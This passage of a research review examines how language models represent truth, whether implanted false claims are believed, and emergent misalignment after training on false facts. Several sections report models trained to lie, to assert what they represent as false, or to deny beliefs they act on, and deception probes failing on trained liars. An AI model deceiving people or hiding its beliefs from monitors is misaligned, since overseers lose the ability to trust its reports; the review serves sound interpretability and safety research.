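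Experiments with Llama 3 8B fit the theory better. When the model completed a fact about the language someone speaks, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Moving the activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. Vicidomini's measurements are also compatible with a comparison inside attention. In all 14 models tested, at the layer where truth was easiest to read, the attention output separated true from false better than the MLP output did.

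The theory implies that a truth direction reflects whatever the model has learned most firmly, whether or not it is true. In the artificial world, the "correct" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in training.

### How many directions truth takes

A model might store truth less neatly for facts it barely knows. To test this, Vicidomini compared a single direction, taken from the differences between paired statements, with a full probe that can use any combination of activations. The gap between their AUCs shows how much information about truth the single direction misses. These are the AUCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

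| Statements | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs of often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from two different datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model could complete only 32% of the facts in a sample from the obscure set. Vicidomini concludes that the truth of known facts lies mostly along a single direction, while the truth of unfamiliar facts is spread over more directions.

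The evidence for this is thin. The gap grew by only 0.011 between common and obscure facts, and the first set was small. Vicidomini also reports that, within a family of models, the gap shrinks as knowledge increases. That holds for the two Llama models, but in the Granite and Gemma pairs the more knowledgeable model had the larger gap, slightly larger for Granite and much larger for Gemma.

Mixing different kinds of statement had a much larger effect, which agrees with the poor transfer between tasks that Poulis and colleagues found. Both probes' scores also clearly dropped on obscure facts, so an uncertain score for an obscure claim may just mean that the model knows little about the subject. Researchers should compare it with the scores of equally obscure true and false statements.

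### Does "false" have its own code?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models represent true and false as related but distinct. They found that the direction that picks out true statements is not the exact reverse of the one that picks out false statements, as it should be if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one scale. They measured the *effective rank* of the two directions, which is close to 1 if the directions lie on one line and 2 if they are entirely separate. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for a simpler probe with the same three classes.

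The way they trained the probes could produce this result even if there were only one scale. Each probe had to separate its class from both of the others, including the invented names. Suppose true statements lie at +1 and false ones at −1 on a single truth axis, and statements with invented names lie at 0 on that axis but at 3 on a second axis for unfamiliar words:

true = (1, 0), false = (−1, 0), neither = (0, 3)

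With equal numbers in each class, the average of the false and invented statements is (−0.5, 1.5), so the difference of means for the "true" probe is (1.5, −1.5). For the "false" probe it is (−1.5, −1.5). These directions are perpendicular, although truth and falsehood are exact opposites in the example, because each direction points away from unfamiliar words as well as from the opposite truth value. The probes in the experiment used a different fitting method, but that method also favors directions that point away from both.

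Their steering experiments don't settle the question either. Moving activations along the sAwMIL direction for "true" made correct answers more likely, and it had a larger effect on them than on random control words. But they didn't steer along the direction for "false", so the experiments give no evidence that models use it separately.

For now, the simpler account fits better, and "false" looks like the low end of "true" for familiar facts. In Bürger and colleagues' equation, true and false statements are opposites along the same directions, and the general direction separates them well for simple facts. In Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism, a false statement is only one that doesn't match the model's memory. Unfamiliarity is probably encoded separately.

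A fairer comparison would use statements about real places the model knows nothing about as a neutral point, and measure the directions from there to known truths and to known falsehoods. If the two directions were opposite, one scale would be enough to describe both. If they weren't, researchers could remove only the direction to falsehoods and check whether the model still recognises true statements but stops rejecting false ones.

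## Probing claims the model was trained on

Researchers can also apply a truth probe to a claim they have implanted in a model through training. If the model repeats the claim without believing it, its activations might still represent the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues ran this test in two ways, and the results differed for many kinds of claim.

### Standard probes

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on ordinary facts unrelated to the implanted claims. They made 200 statements from a dataset that sorts real companies, artists, plants and other things into 14 categories. Each statement described one of these things, listed two possible categories and ended with either the right or the wrong one. They fitted a logistic regression to the final token's activations in layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama, and checked that it also worked on Marks and Tegmark's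 simple statements.

They then applied the probe to questions about the implanted claim that had two possible answers. For the cake claim, one copy of a question would end with 450°F and the other with 350°F. A question counted towards belief only if the probe got both copies wrong, classifying 450°F as true and 350°F as false. A probe that guessed at random on each copy would do this a quarter of the time.

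By this measure, SDF models represented most implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. The main exceptions were the most egregious claims. But models that had only read a persuasive prompt scored about the same, even though they often abandoned the claim in a debate. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence of lasting belief, as Schouten and colleagues' results on context also suggest. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had learned something false and should scrutinise it, the probe's belief rate fell more for prompted claims than for SDF claims. The models' answers showed the same pattern.

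The probes were less reliable in chats where the assistant stated the claim in a full sentence. There they often classified false claims as true even in the model that had not been trained on them.

Sutradhar and Roger's method of translating activations into words gives similar evidence for SDF. When a model trained on one false fact processed other false facts, the translations included words such as "false", but they didn't when it processed the fact it had learned. The model would have denied the other facts, so they had it process answers written by another model, and some of the difference could come from the unfamiliar text. However, they found similar results when the models only read the prompt.

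### Adversarial probes

A standard probe can show that an implanted claim resembles a fact in one direction, but the two could still differ in other directions. Slocum and colleagues therefore fitted *adversarial probes* to look for any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths.

Researchers used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. Each of the resulting 60 subjects had its own true and false statements. They fitted a probe to the layer 15 activations for 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this for every subject. When the remaining subject was cakes, for example, the probe couldn't have memorised the answer, so it had to rely on something that false claims about gravity, bees and the Berlin Wall share with false claims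 about cakes.

The implanted claims need to include true ones because, if they were all false, a probe could pick out the false claims just by detecting which claims came from recent synthetic documents.

These probes correctly identified most of the implanted false claims, including many that the standard probes had classified as true. They missed all five claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the team left out the true implants, the probes caught more of the before-cutoff claims but still missed all the after-cutoff claims and some of the others. SDF therefore leaves signs of recent synthetic training, but the probes couldn't use those signs to detect the most plausible claims.

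Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that escaped detection as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. This means only that a probe fitted to 59 other subjects could not tell them apart, and one fitted to hundreds of subjects might do better. The result for events after the training cutoff is unsurprising, because the model had never learned what really happened and so had no contrary knowledge that could mark the claim as false.

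### Why a probe can separate claims the model believes

The probes that caught some of the claims may have detected something other than the model knowing they were false. To check what one of these probes had detected, Slocum and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits activations into many features, most of which respond to one recognisable kind of text. They compared each feature's direction with the probe's and examined the 20 strongest matches.

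Some of the features were ones a truth probe should use. Features for conspiracy theories and for false claims about geography and history pointed towards "false", and a feature for labels such as "True" and "False" pointed towards "true".

Other features had less to do with truth. A feature that responds to hypothetical questions, such as how much helium it would take to lift an elephant, pointed towards "false". Features for statistically normal things and for cautious or traditional choices pointed towards "true". The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have learned to associate implanted falsehoods with surprise.

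An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Each statement has a truth value that the model uses and a second value for how normal it seems. The standard probe reads only the truth value, and the adversarial probe reads the sum of the two values.

| Statement | Truth | Normality | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary true statement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
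| An ordinary false statement | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cakes bake at 450°F (implanted) | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Cakes bake at 350°F (original) | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The adversarial probe classifies all four statements correctly, even though this model believes that cakes bake at 450°F and has only learned that the claim is unusual. The true implants should make a probe less likely to rely on normality, but it still could, because documents that defend a false claim against common knowledge probably describe the claim as surprising more often than documents about a true claim do.

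The hypothetical feature is harder to interpret. It might be another trace of the documents' style, or the model might store an egregious claim partly as a thought experiment, which would be closer to storing it under a context than to believing it. The gravity model's conflicting answers would fit the second explanation. To find out, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the model's answers change.

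### Separating belief from mention

A probe that picks out an implanted claim could also be responding to how prominent the claim's subject has become. Slocum and colleagues measured prominence separately by counting any reference to the subject as a mention, whether the model agreed with the claim or with the truth. For the false story about Relyvrio's approval, naming the drug or the committee's vote counted.

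The questions ranged from closely related ones, such as how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, to unrelated ones containing words that might prompt the model to bring up the subject. One was how to make committee votes emotionally moving in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The model suggested a character whose sister had died of ALS and who was now reviewing the Relyvrio results. Without any controls, SDF models brought up their subject far more often than the original model did.

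This prominence also explains why the models named the claim about as often when asked for a falsehood as when asked for a recently learned truth. They did better when a second model that didn't know the claim questioned them for four turns. They also often named the claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, probably because the documents had described the claims as surprising. None of these answers shows that a model doubts the claim.

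Traces of the subject appear even when a model reads text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and finetuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

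They translated δ into words and had another model judge how many of the top 20 words related to the training subject. Between 20% and 80% did, depending on the model and the type of training. For a small model trained on the cake claim, the top words included "Culinary". When they added more of δ to that model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

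An AI agent that had information from the activation differences and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 finetuned models, 20 of which were SDF models. Without the activation differences, an agent with 50 questions identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the models used this direction. They replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations that lay along δ with the same part from the original model. The finetuned model became worse at predicting its training documents and, in the Qwen and Llama models, better at predicting ordinary web text. It had apparently learned to keep the subject ready at all times, which helps when every document is about cakes and hurts otherwise. (In the Gemma model, the effect on web text was no larger than for control directions.)

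This kind of trace doesn't show whether the model treats the claim as true, because a model trained on 40,000 documents that debunk the 450°F claim would probably also represent cakes while processing text about something else.

### Reducing mention without reducing belief

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens these traces. Minder and colleagues found a clear reduction after adding only 4,000 web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents. When they added 40,000 web texts, the agent's descriptions scored no better on average than descriptions that named only the general subject. In the smallest Llama model, adding 4,000 web texts reduced the traces to the normal level but also reduced belief in the false claims. Belief fell much less in the other two models.

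Slocum and colleagues got the best balance by combining web pages with the tag at the start of each document. This almost removed the models' ability to name what they had learned and had little effect on belief, though the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more than the original model did. Including the tag in the training objective reduced belief, and leaving out the web pages made the models mention the subject more. Penalising the model for changing its predictions on web text also helped, though less than the tag did. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 made the models mention the subject less but also reduced belief.

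These controls matter for interpreting the adversarial probes because Slocum and colleagues left the web pages out of that experiment to save computing time. Spreading the training over 40 subjects may have had a similar effect to mixing in other text, but nobody has checked whether the probes would find the same claims with stronger controls.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

If a model believes a new claim, its representation of related claims should change too. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this in Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. The researcher trained each model on 40,000 to 80,000 documents to implant one of three false claims: the cake claim, a claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, or a claim that the results of arithmetic depend on where one is.

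For each claim, the researcher wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements. For example, if there were a new dwarf planet, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula. A probe fitted to statements about Spanish words then assigned each statement a probability of being true. The table shows the average probability before and after training.

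| Model and claim | Implanted claim | Statements it makes more likely | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cake | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, arithmetic | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, cake | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
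| 8B, arithmetic | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the smaller model, related statements became more probable for all three claims, but the scores of unrelated statements changed as well. In the larger model, the scores of unrelated statements changed less, and related statements clearly became more probable only for the arithmetic claim. The cake claim's score in this model rose a lot but ended just below one half, so the probe did not clearly classify the claim as true or false.

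Low initial scores tended to rise and high ones to fall. According to the post, this means that confident beliefs are not especially stable. Chance could explain part of the pattern, because a score that is unusually low by chance tends to be higher the next time. But scores for unrelated statements showed no such trend, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

Training on false claims also made it harder to separate plain truths from plain falsehoods, such as whether Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probe didn't restore it. The post attributes the drop to the falsehood of the claims because training on two sets of ordinary dialogues left the gap at 0.88 or 0.89, but training on mathematics reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false claims did. A fairer control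 would be synthetic documents about true claims, as in Slocum and colleagues' probe experiment.

With a small change, the same method could help identify rejection. A model that has learned to reject the 450°F claim should raise its score for "Some people recommend baking cakes at 450°F" but not for "Commercial bakeries need ovens built for higher temperatures". A model that believes the claim should raise both scores, and one that has not learned about it should raise neither.

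### Four standards for a belief representation

These experiments assume that a probe's output is related to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. Meeting each standard is a matter of degree.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Researchers can't include the implanted claim in this check because they are trying to find out its score, so they have to validate the probe on ordinary facts first, as Slocum and colleagues did. They should also do this in the trained model, since training can weaken the separation between truth and falsehood. Accuracy alone is too weak a standard because other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of facts. In earlier work, Herrmann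 and Levinstein found that adding negated sentences lowered one probe's accuracy on common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

*Coherence* means that the scores fit together logically. Sentences with the same meaning should get the same score, and a statement and its negation should get probabilities that add up to 1. Slocum and colleagues partly build this in by requiring the probe to reverse its classification of both answers. The scores in the LessWrong post are only roughly coherent. In the table, the average scores for the related statements and their negations add up to between 0.87 and 1.23 before training, and between 0.80 and 1.25 after it. Coherence is also too weak on its own, because scores that track common belief can be just as coherent as scores that track truth, which is why CCS can mistake one for the other.

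A representation meets the standard of *uniformity* if the same way of reading it works across subjects. Slocum and colleagues fitted their standard probe to categories of companies and plants, and it worked fairly well on cakes and elections but less reliably on chats. Their adversarial probe also worked across many subjects, but it relied partly on how normal a claim seemed, so a uniform representation can still represent something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a mainly practical standard. A model could keep track of truth differently in each field, but researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs on a new subject.

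The last standard is *use*, which means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. The expected change isn't always as clear, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, and accurate beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

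The evidence on implanted claims is weakest on whether a model uses its representation of their truth. Marks and Tegmark showed that a truth direction affects a model's judgements of ordinary facts. Minder and colleagues showed that finetuned models use a direction for their training subject, but that direction concerns whether the subject is mentioned. Neither the LessWrong post nor Slocum and colleagues' probe experiments include a test of whether shifting the representation of "cakes bake at 450°F" towards "false" makes the model program the smart oven for 350°F.

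Even a representation that met all four standards would not be enough to show that a model rejects a claim, because the 450°F claim should score low whether the model rejects it or was never trained on it. A separate known-false state would have to be present only in the first case.

### A test for a separate known-false state

Researchers could look for such a state by comparing claims that a model believes, rejects, has seen only in quotation, or doesn't know. The model would need equal exposure to each kind of claim, because otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting how often a claim appeared in training.

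Researchers could write 200 recommendations from invented baking institutes and split them at random into believed, rejected, quoted and unknown groups of 50. For the first three groups, the documents would report only what the institute recommends, so they would be the same whichever verdict the model learned. The model would learn the verdict through in-context distillation, from a teacher whose prompt states that tests confirmed the recommendation, refuted it or have not settled it. Documents for the unknown group would mention the institute equally often but leave out the recommendation.

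Training four copies of the model would let each claim appear once in each group, so differences in content cancel out. Researchers should also spread the groups evenly over the training run, since Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that activations carry information about when a model learned something.

Before using any probes, researchers would have to show that the training had worked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that they can't assume the model believes an implanted claim and must check each one. They would need to check rejection in the same way. A claim should stay in the rejected group only if the model can describe the recommendation, treats the claim as false when making decisions, and maintains that it is false in a debate.

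The researchers would then present each claim as a plain statement, without a verdict, and record the activations. In a simple model, the average activation vector for a group is

h = μ + bt + ms + rk

where t is the truth direction, s represents exposure to the claim and k is the possible known-false direction. The groups have these values:

| Group | b (truth) | m (exposure) | r (known false) |
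|---|---|---|---|
| Believed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quoted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the averages for believed and rejected claims and subtracting twice the average for quoted claims gives

(t + s) + (−t + s + k) − 2s = k

If rejection is only the low end of the truth scale, the result should be zero. In practice, rejection may be weaker than belief. If b = −0.6 for rejected claims, for example, 0.4t would remain. Researchers should therefore fit t to ordinary facts and remove any part of the result that lies along it. What remains should identify rejected claims left out of the calculation, and do so better than the same calculation with shuffled group labels. To compare scores between copies of the model, researchers could divide them by the spread of scores on unrelated prompts, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) does.

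A direction found this way might represent only the words the teacher used to deny things. Testing it on common myths the model already knew would help check this. If k represents knowing that a claim is false, it should also be present for a familiar myth, but not for an equally false statement that nobody has ever believed.

The last step is to intervene. Researchers could remove k from the activations for rejected claims and add it to those for quoted ones.

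| Change | If there is a separate known-false state | If rejection is only low truth |
|---|---|---|
| Remove k from a rejected claim | The model still describes the claim but stops treating it as false | No change |
| Add k to a quoted claim | The model starts treating it as false | No change |
| Shift a rejected claim towards "true" along t | The model may still treat it as false | The model starts to accept it |

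Decisions such as oven settings should count for more than answers of "true" or "false", since a direction that merely promotes the word "false" would change those answers. The comparison also needs control directions. Minder and colleagues used the difference between two activations in ordinary text, because a completely random direction may have almost no effect on a model.

Researchers have done several parts of this test separately. Slocum and colleagues compared implanted claims, including true ones, with ordinary facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared true, false and unknown statements but didn't train the models on them. *Layer of Truth* (2025) is the closest precedent for controlling exposure. It mixes false claims into continued pretraining in controlled amounts and probes the model at several points during training. Penman trained models to reject claims but didn't probe their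 activations. None of these studies compared rejected and quoted claims with equal exposure, or intervened on whatever distinguishes them.

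## Models that assert what they represent as false

Weight editing often leads to assertion without belief, in which a model states the new claim but still represents the original fact as true. *Knowingly Wrong*, a paper mostly by researchers at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, suggests that this state can also cause harm. In its experiments, models trained on false but harmless answers began to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

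Researchers call this kind of spread from one narrow area *emergent misalignment*. Until then, they had mostly produced it by training models on openly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice.

### Training on increasingly wrong answers

The first experiment used arithmetic problems, trivia, and questions about cooking and the rules of sports. The team prompted a model to answer incorrectly, then had it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each version was, and the team sorted the versions into five levels. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, for example, the model answered Madrid at level one, London at level three, and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" at level five. Madrid and London seem about equally wrong, so the levels are approximate.

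The team removed the prompts and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level in each domain, plus further copies on correct answers. They then asked the copies two sets of unrelated questions. The Betley questions come from the first paper on emergent misalignment, and the AISI questions from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute.

In mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong solutions and over 60% of the time after training on the most wrong ones. In all four domains, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after learning them. The magnitude of this correlation was above 0.8 on the Betley questions and 0.7 on the AISI questions. Training reduced the model's general abilities only slightly.

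The team measured the trained models' beliefs in three ways, and the results conflicted. In open-ended answers, the models were about as wrong as their training data. In multiple-choice questions, they still gave the true answer more probability than the wrong ones. But a truth probe separated the trained answers from the truth less well as those answers became more wrong. The team calls this conflict *internal inconsistency* and suggests it leads to misalignment.

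### Training on a single false fact

Developers rarely train models on nonsense, but they do update individual facts, so the second experiment changed one fact at a time. The team started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 for which a probe showed that the original model clearly favoured the truth, such as the fact that the UK voted to leave the European Union in 2016.

The model wrote the training answers itself, under one of three prompts. The *instructed training* prompt described a model that answers questions about the topic incorrectly, based on a stated false claim (such as Remain winning by 52% to 48%), and never admits that the claim is false. The *coherent-story training* prompt described a world in which the claim was true, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this. The control prompt gave the true version. The 120 questions for each fact didn't presuppose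 either outcome, and some were practical, such as a request to plan a weekend in Paris for someone living in London. The team again removed the prompts before training.

To measure how much of the original belief remained, they ran a truth probe on true and false statements about the fact and calculated

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Dividing by s makes the results comparable between facts. Here is how this would work for the baking claim, with invented numbers and s = 1.5.

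| Model | Mean score, 350°F statements | Mean score, 450°F statements | Surviving belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | −3.0 | 4 |
| After instructed training | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| After coherent-story training | −0.6 | 0.9 | −1 |

The figure in the first row is the model's prior belief. The figure in the last row is negative because the false claim now scores higher than the true one. The measure is relative, so a positive value doesn't mean that the probe classifies the false claim as false. In the second row, for example, both kinds of statement score above zero.

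After instructed training, every model asserted its false fact when asked new questions about it, but the models that kept more of their belief in the true fact were more misaligned. Across the facts, this remaining belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The exception was a fact about Pluto, which made the model more misaligned than its remaining belief predicted. Models trained on the true versions of the facts were misaligned at the same rate as the original model.

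On the AISI questions, coherent-story training misaligned the model less than instructed training for 11 of the 12 facts and equally for the other, about mitochondria. On the Betley questions, it misaligned the model less for all 12, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 experiments. Most coherent-story models had a surviving belief below zero, meaning the probe ranked the false claim above the truth.

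Screening the data would not have revealed the risk. A safety classifier and a language model judge each flagged at most about 2% of any false-fact dataset, but at least three quarters of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

### Does the inconsistency cause the misalignment?

The correlation of 0.77 is based on only twelve facts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.93 by the standard approximation. The 0.96 seems to leave out Pluto, since the team gives the same figure in a comparison that excludes Pluto.

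How well the model knew each fact might explain both results. A textbook fact should be harder to dislodge than a news item. Denying it is also more absurd, and the first experiment linked absurdity to misalignment. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for facts such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

Comparing two kinds of training on the same fact avoids this problem but introduces another, because the two sets of answers are worded differently. The team removed the prompts, so the trained model never saw an instruction to lie or a description of another world, and any difference had to come from the answers. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two sets apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it hadn't seen. The instructed answers also scored higher for sycophancy on all seven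 facts that the team checked with *persona vectors*, which are directions in activation space associated with character traits. Even when the same amount of belief survived, misalignment rose more slowly after coherent-story training, so surviving belief can't be the whole explanation.

A more serious problem is that the two experiments gave opposite probe results. Models in the first experiment were more misaligned when the probe was worse at distinguishing the trained answers from the truth, whereas models in the second were more misaligned when the probe still favoured the truth. The first experiment supports the inconsistency explanation only if the multiple-choice probabilities measure belief better than the probe does.

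Those probabilities may reflect the format of the question instead. The training answers were ordinary sentences, so the false answers may not have carried over to a task in which the models choose a letter. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe another harmless way a model's outputs can conflict. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It output "yes" every time, although half did not follow. Yet the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, and a probe reached 0.96. Correcting the model's strong bias towards "yes" with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

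Other accounts of emergent misalignment don't require a lasting conflict between what a model says and what it believes. OpenAI found an internal pattern that became more active in misaligned models, and adjusting it could make a model more or less aligned. On this account, models learn to imitate a type of person from the training text, perhaps a careless or misleading one. A model would have to recognise answers as wrong to infer that a dishonest person wrote them, but it wouldn't have to keep believing the truth afterwards.

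Similarity between the training data and the test questions matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict which questions would bring out bad behaviour from how close the original model's representations of them were to those of the training data. Closer questions tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. One kind of false answer might therefore look more damaging than another because it is more similar to the test questions. General questions can also miss misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, but gave many to two of them when a coding prompt came first.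 Coherent-story models might likewise behave worse in conversations about the fact they learned.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that misalignment can come with a change in what a model represents as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice and probed how it represented statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. The representations moved 28% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one, far more than they did after ordinary role-play training. The model hadn't been trained on these statements, so the finding doesn't contradict the results in which belief survived, but it does mean that a misaligned model's other beliefs may change. The truth direction also changed considerably (its cosine similarity with the direction before training was about 0.58), so a probe fitted before training could misread the trained model.

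### An experiment that could show cause

To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to vary the model's belief while keeping the training answers the same. They could invent an election and use SDF to convince one copy of a model that party A had won and another that party B had won. They would then train copies of each on the same answers.

| Belief before training | Answers say A won | Answers say B won |
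|---|---|---|
| A won | Little misalignment | More misalignment |
| B won | More misalignment | Little misalignment |

If this pattern appeared across many invented elections, neither the wording nor the absurdity of the answers could explain it. The pattern would show that contradicting a model's beliefs causes misalignment, but OpenAI's account predicts the same pattern, because a model that believes B won would attribute the answers about A to a careless or dishonest person.

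To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to change the surviving belief after training. They could shift the trained model's activations for the true fact towards "false", or train the model on the coherent story until the false claim replaced the truth, and then repeat the misalignment questions. If a lasting conflict causes the misalignment, either change should reduce it. As controls, they could shift the activations in unrelated directions and train the model for just as long on an unrelated story, to check whether any disturbance has the same effect.

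### What changes when a model is told to deceive

Researchers can also produce false assertions without any training, by instructing the model to make them. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models label simple statements "True" or "False" under an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 97% of affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction, but 10% when told to be dishonest and answer incorrectly. Not every model complied, and Mistral 7B still labelled 92% correctly.

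The team then used sparse autoencoders to compare the models' activations. On average, the features were nearly the same under honest and neutral instructions but changed sharply under the deceptive one, most of all between layers 10 and 16 of Llama's 32. Some features were active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction. These features may only have responded to the instruction itself, and the team didn't alter them to see whether the answers changed.

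Linear probes could predict the models' answers under all three instructions. Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the factual information and that later layers select the opposite word. But if a model lies consistently in a true-or-false task, its answer is always the reverse of the truth. A probe that detects the truth and reverses it will make the same predictions as one that detects the planned answer, so these probes can't show which of the two the activations contain.

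Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated how misleading this can be. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. With allies, the truth and the required answer are identical, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be detecting either one. With rivals they are opposites, and therefore

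AUC for the truth + AUC for the required answer = 1

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. The same probe had an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer, so its low AUC for the truth doesn't show that the model had started representing its lies as true. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth perfectly.

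The prompt stated the secret bit, so the second probe may have found only a copy of it. When models had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe could still recover it from the later layers, but none of those models lied reliably.

This ambiguity could explain the odd probe results in *Knowingly Wrong*. If the probe partly detects which answer the model is inclined to give, it would start to classify very wrong answers as true once the model had learned to give them, whether or not the model still represented them as false. Surviving belief could have the same flaw and partly measure how thoroughly a model learned its new answer. Researchers could check this by training the model to give false answers on other subjects, then fitting a probe on statements about those subjects, labelled by whether they are actually true.

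### Models that make errors only in marked contexts

An earlier experiment separated truth from output more clearly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In one addition task, the model had to accept a sum under Bob's name only if its first digit was one too high. Bob's answers therefore conflict with the correct ones on many questions, but not all.

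The team fitted probes on Alice's examples and applied them to Bob's. They measured success by

(AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It still recovered 75% when the team fitted the probe only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. There the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. The probes worked best in the middle layers and became less predictable in later ones, closer to the output.

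Training rewarded these models for retaining the truth, because they had to use it whenever Alice's name appeared. The instructed training on a false fact never rewarded the true answer. It is therefore more surprising when a model still represents the truth after that training, and further training might remove that representation.

### How far assertion and belief can separate

The results from Alice and Bob are good evidence that a model's activations can contain the correct answer while the model gives a different one. A stronger separation requires the model to use the truth somewhere, and a probe can't show that it does. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained model's activations along the recovered truth direction, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

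Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, provide better evidence of use. They point out that a model trained to say something false might come to believe it, or might learn the answer as a reflex without representing it as false. They therefore trained models to act on a belief while denying it. One model treated its user as female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The Qwen 3.6 27B versions of this model and its male counterpart relied on the trained gender in 78% of situations that hadn't appeared in their training.

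Probes were poor at detecting these lies. A common type of deception probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models prompted to lie and 0.52 on the trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe, which reads the activations when a model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the team had selected examples in which the belief was visible in that reasoning.

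*Knowingly Wrong* has no comparable evidence that its models use the truth they still represent. The training answers included practical tasks that relied on the false fact, so a model with a high surviving belief might still plan a trip as if the UK had never left the European Union. Such a model could count as believing the false claim under the definition used here, whatever the probe indicates. Tests like those of Slocum and colleagues, especially the debate and the Fermi estimates, would show whether the true fact still affects anything the model does.

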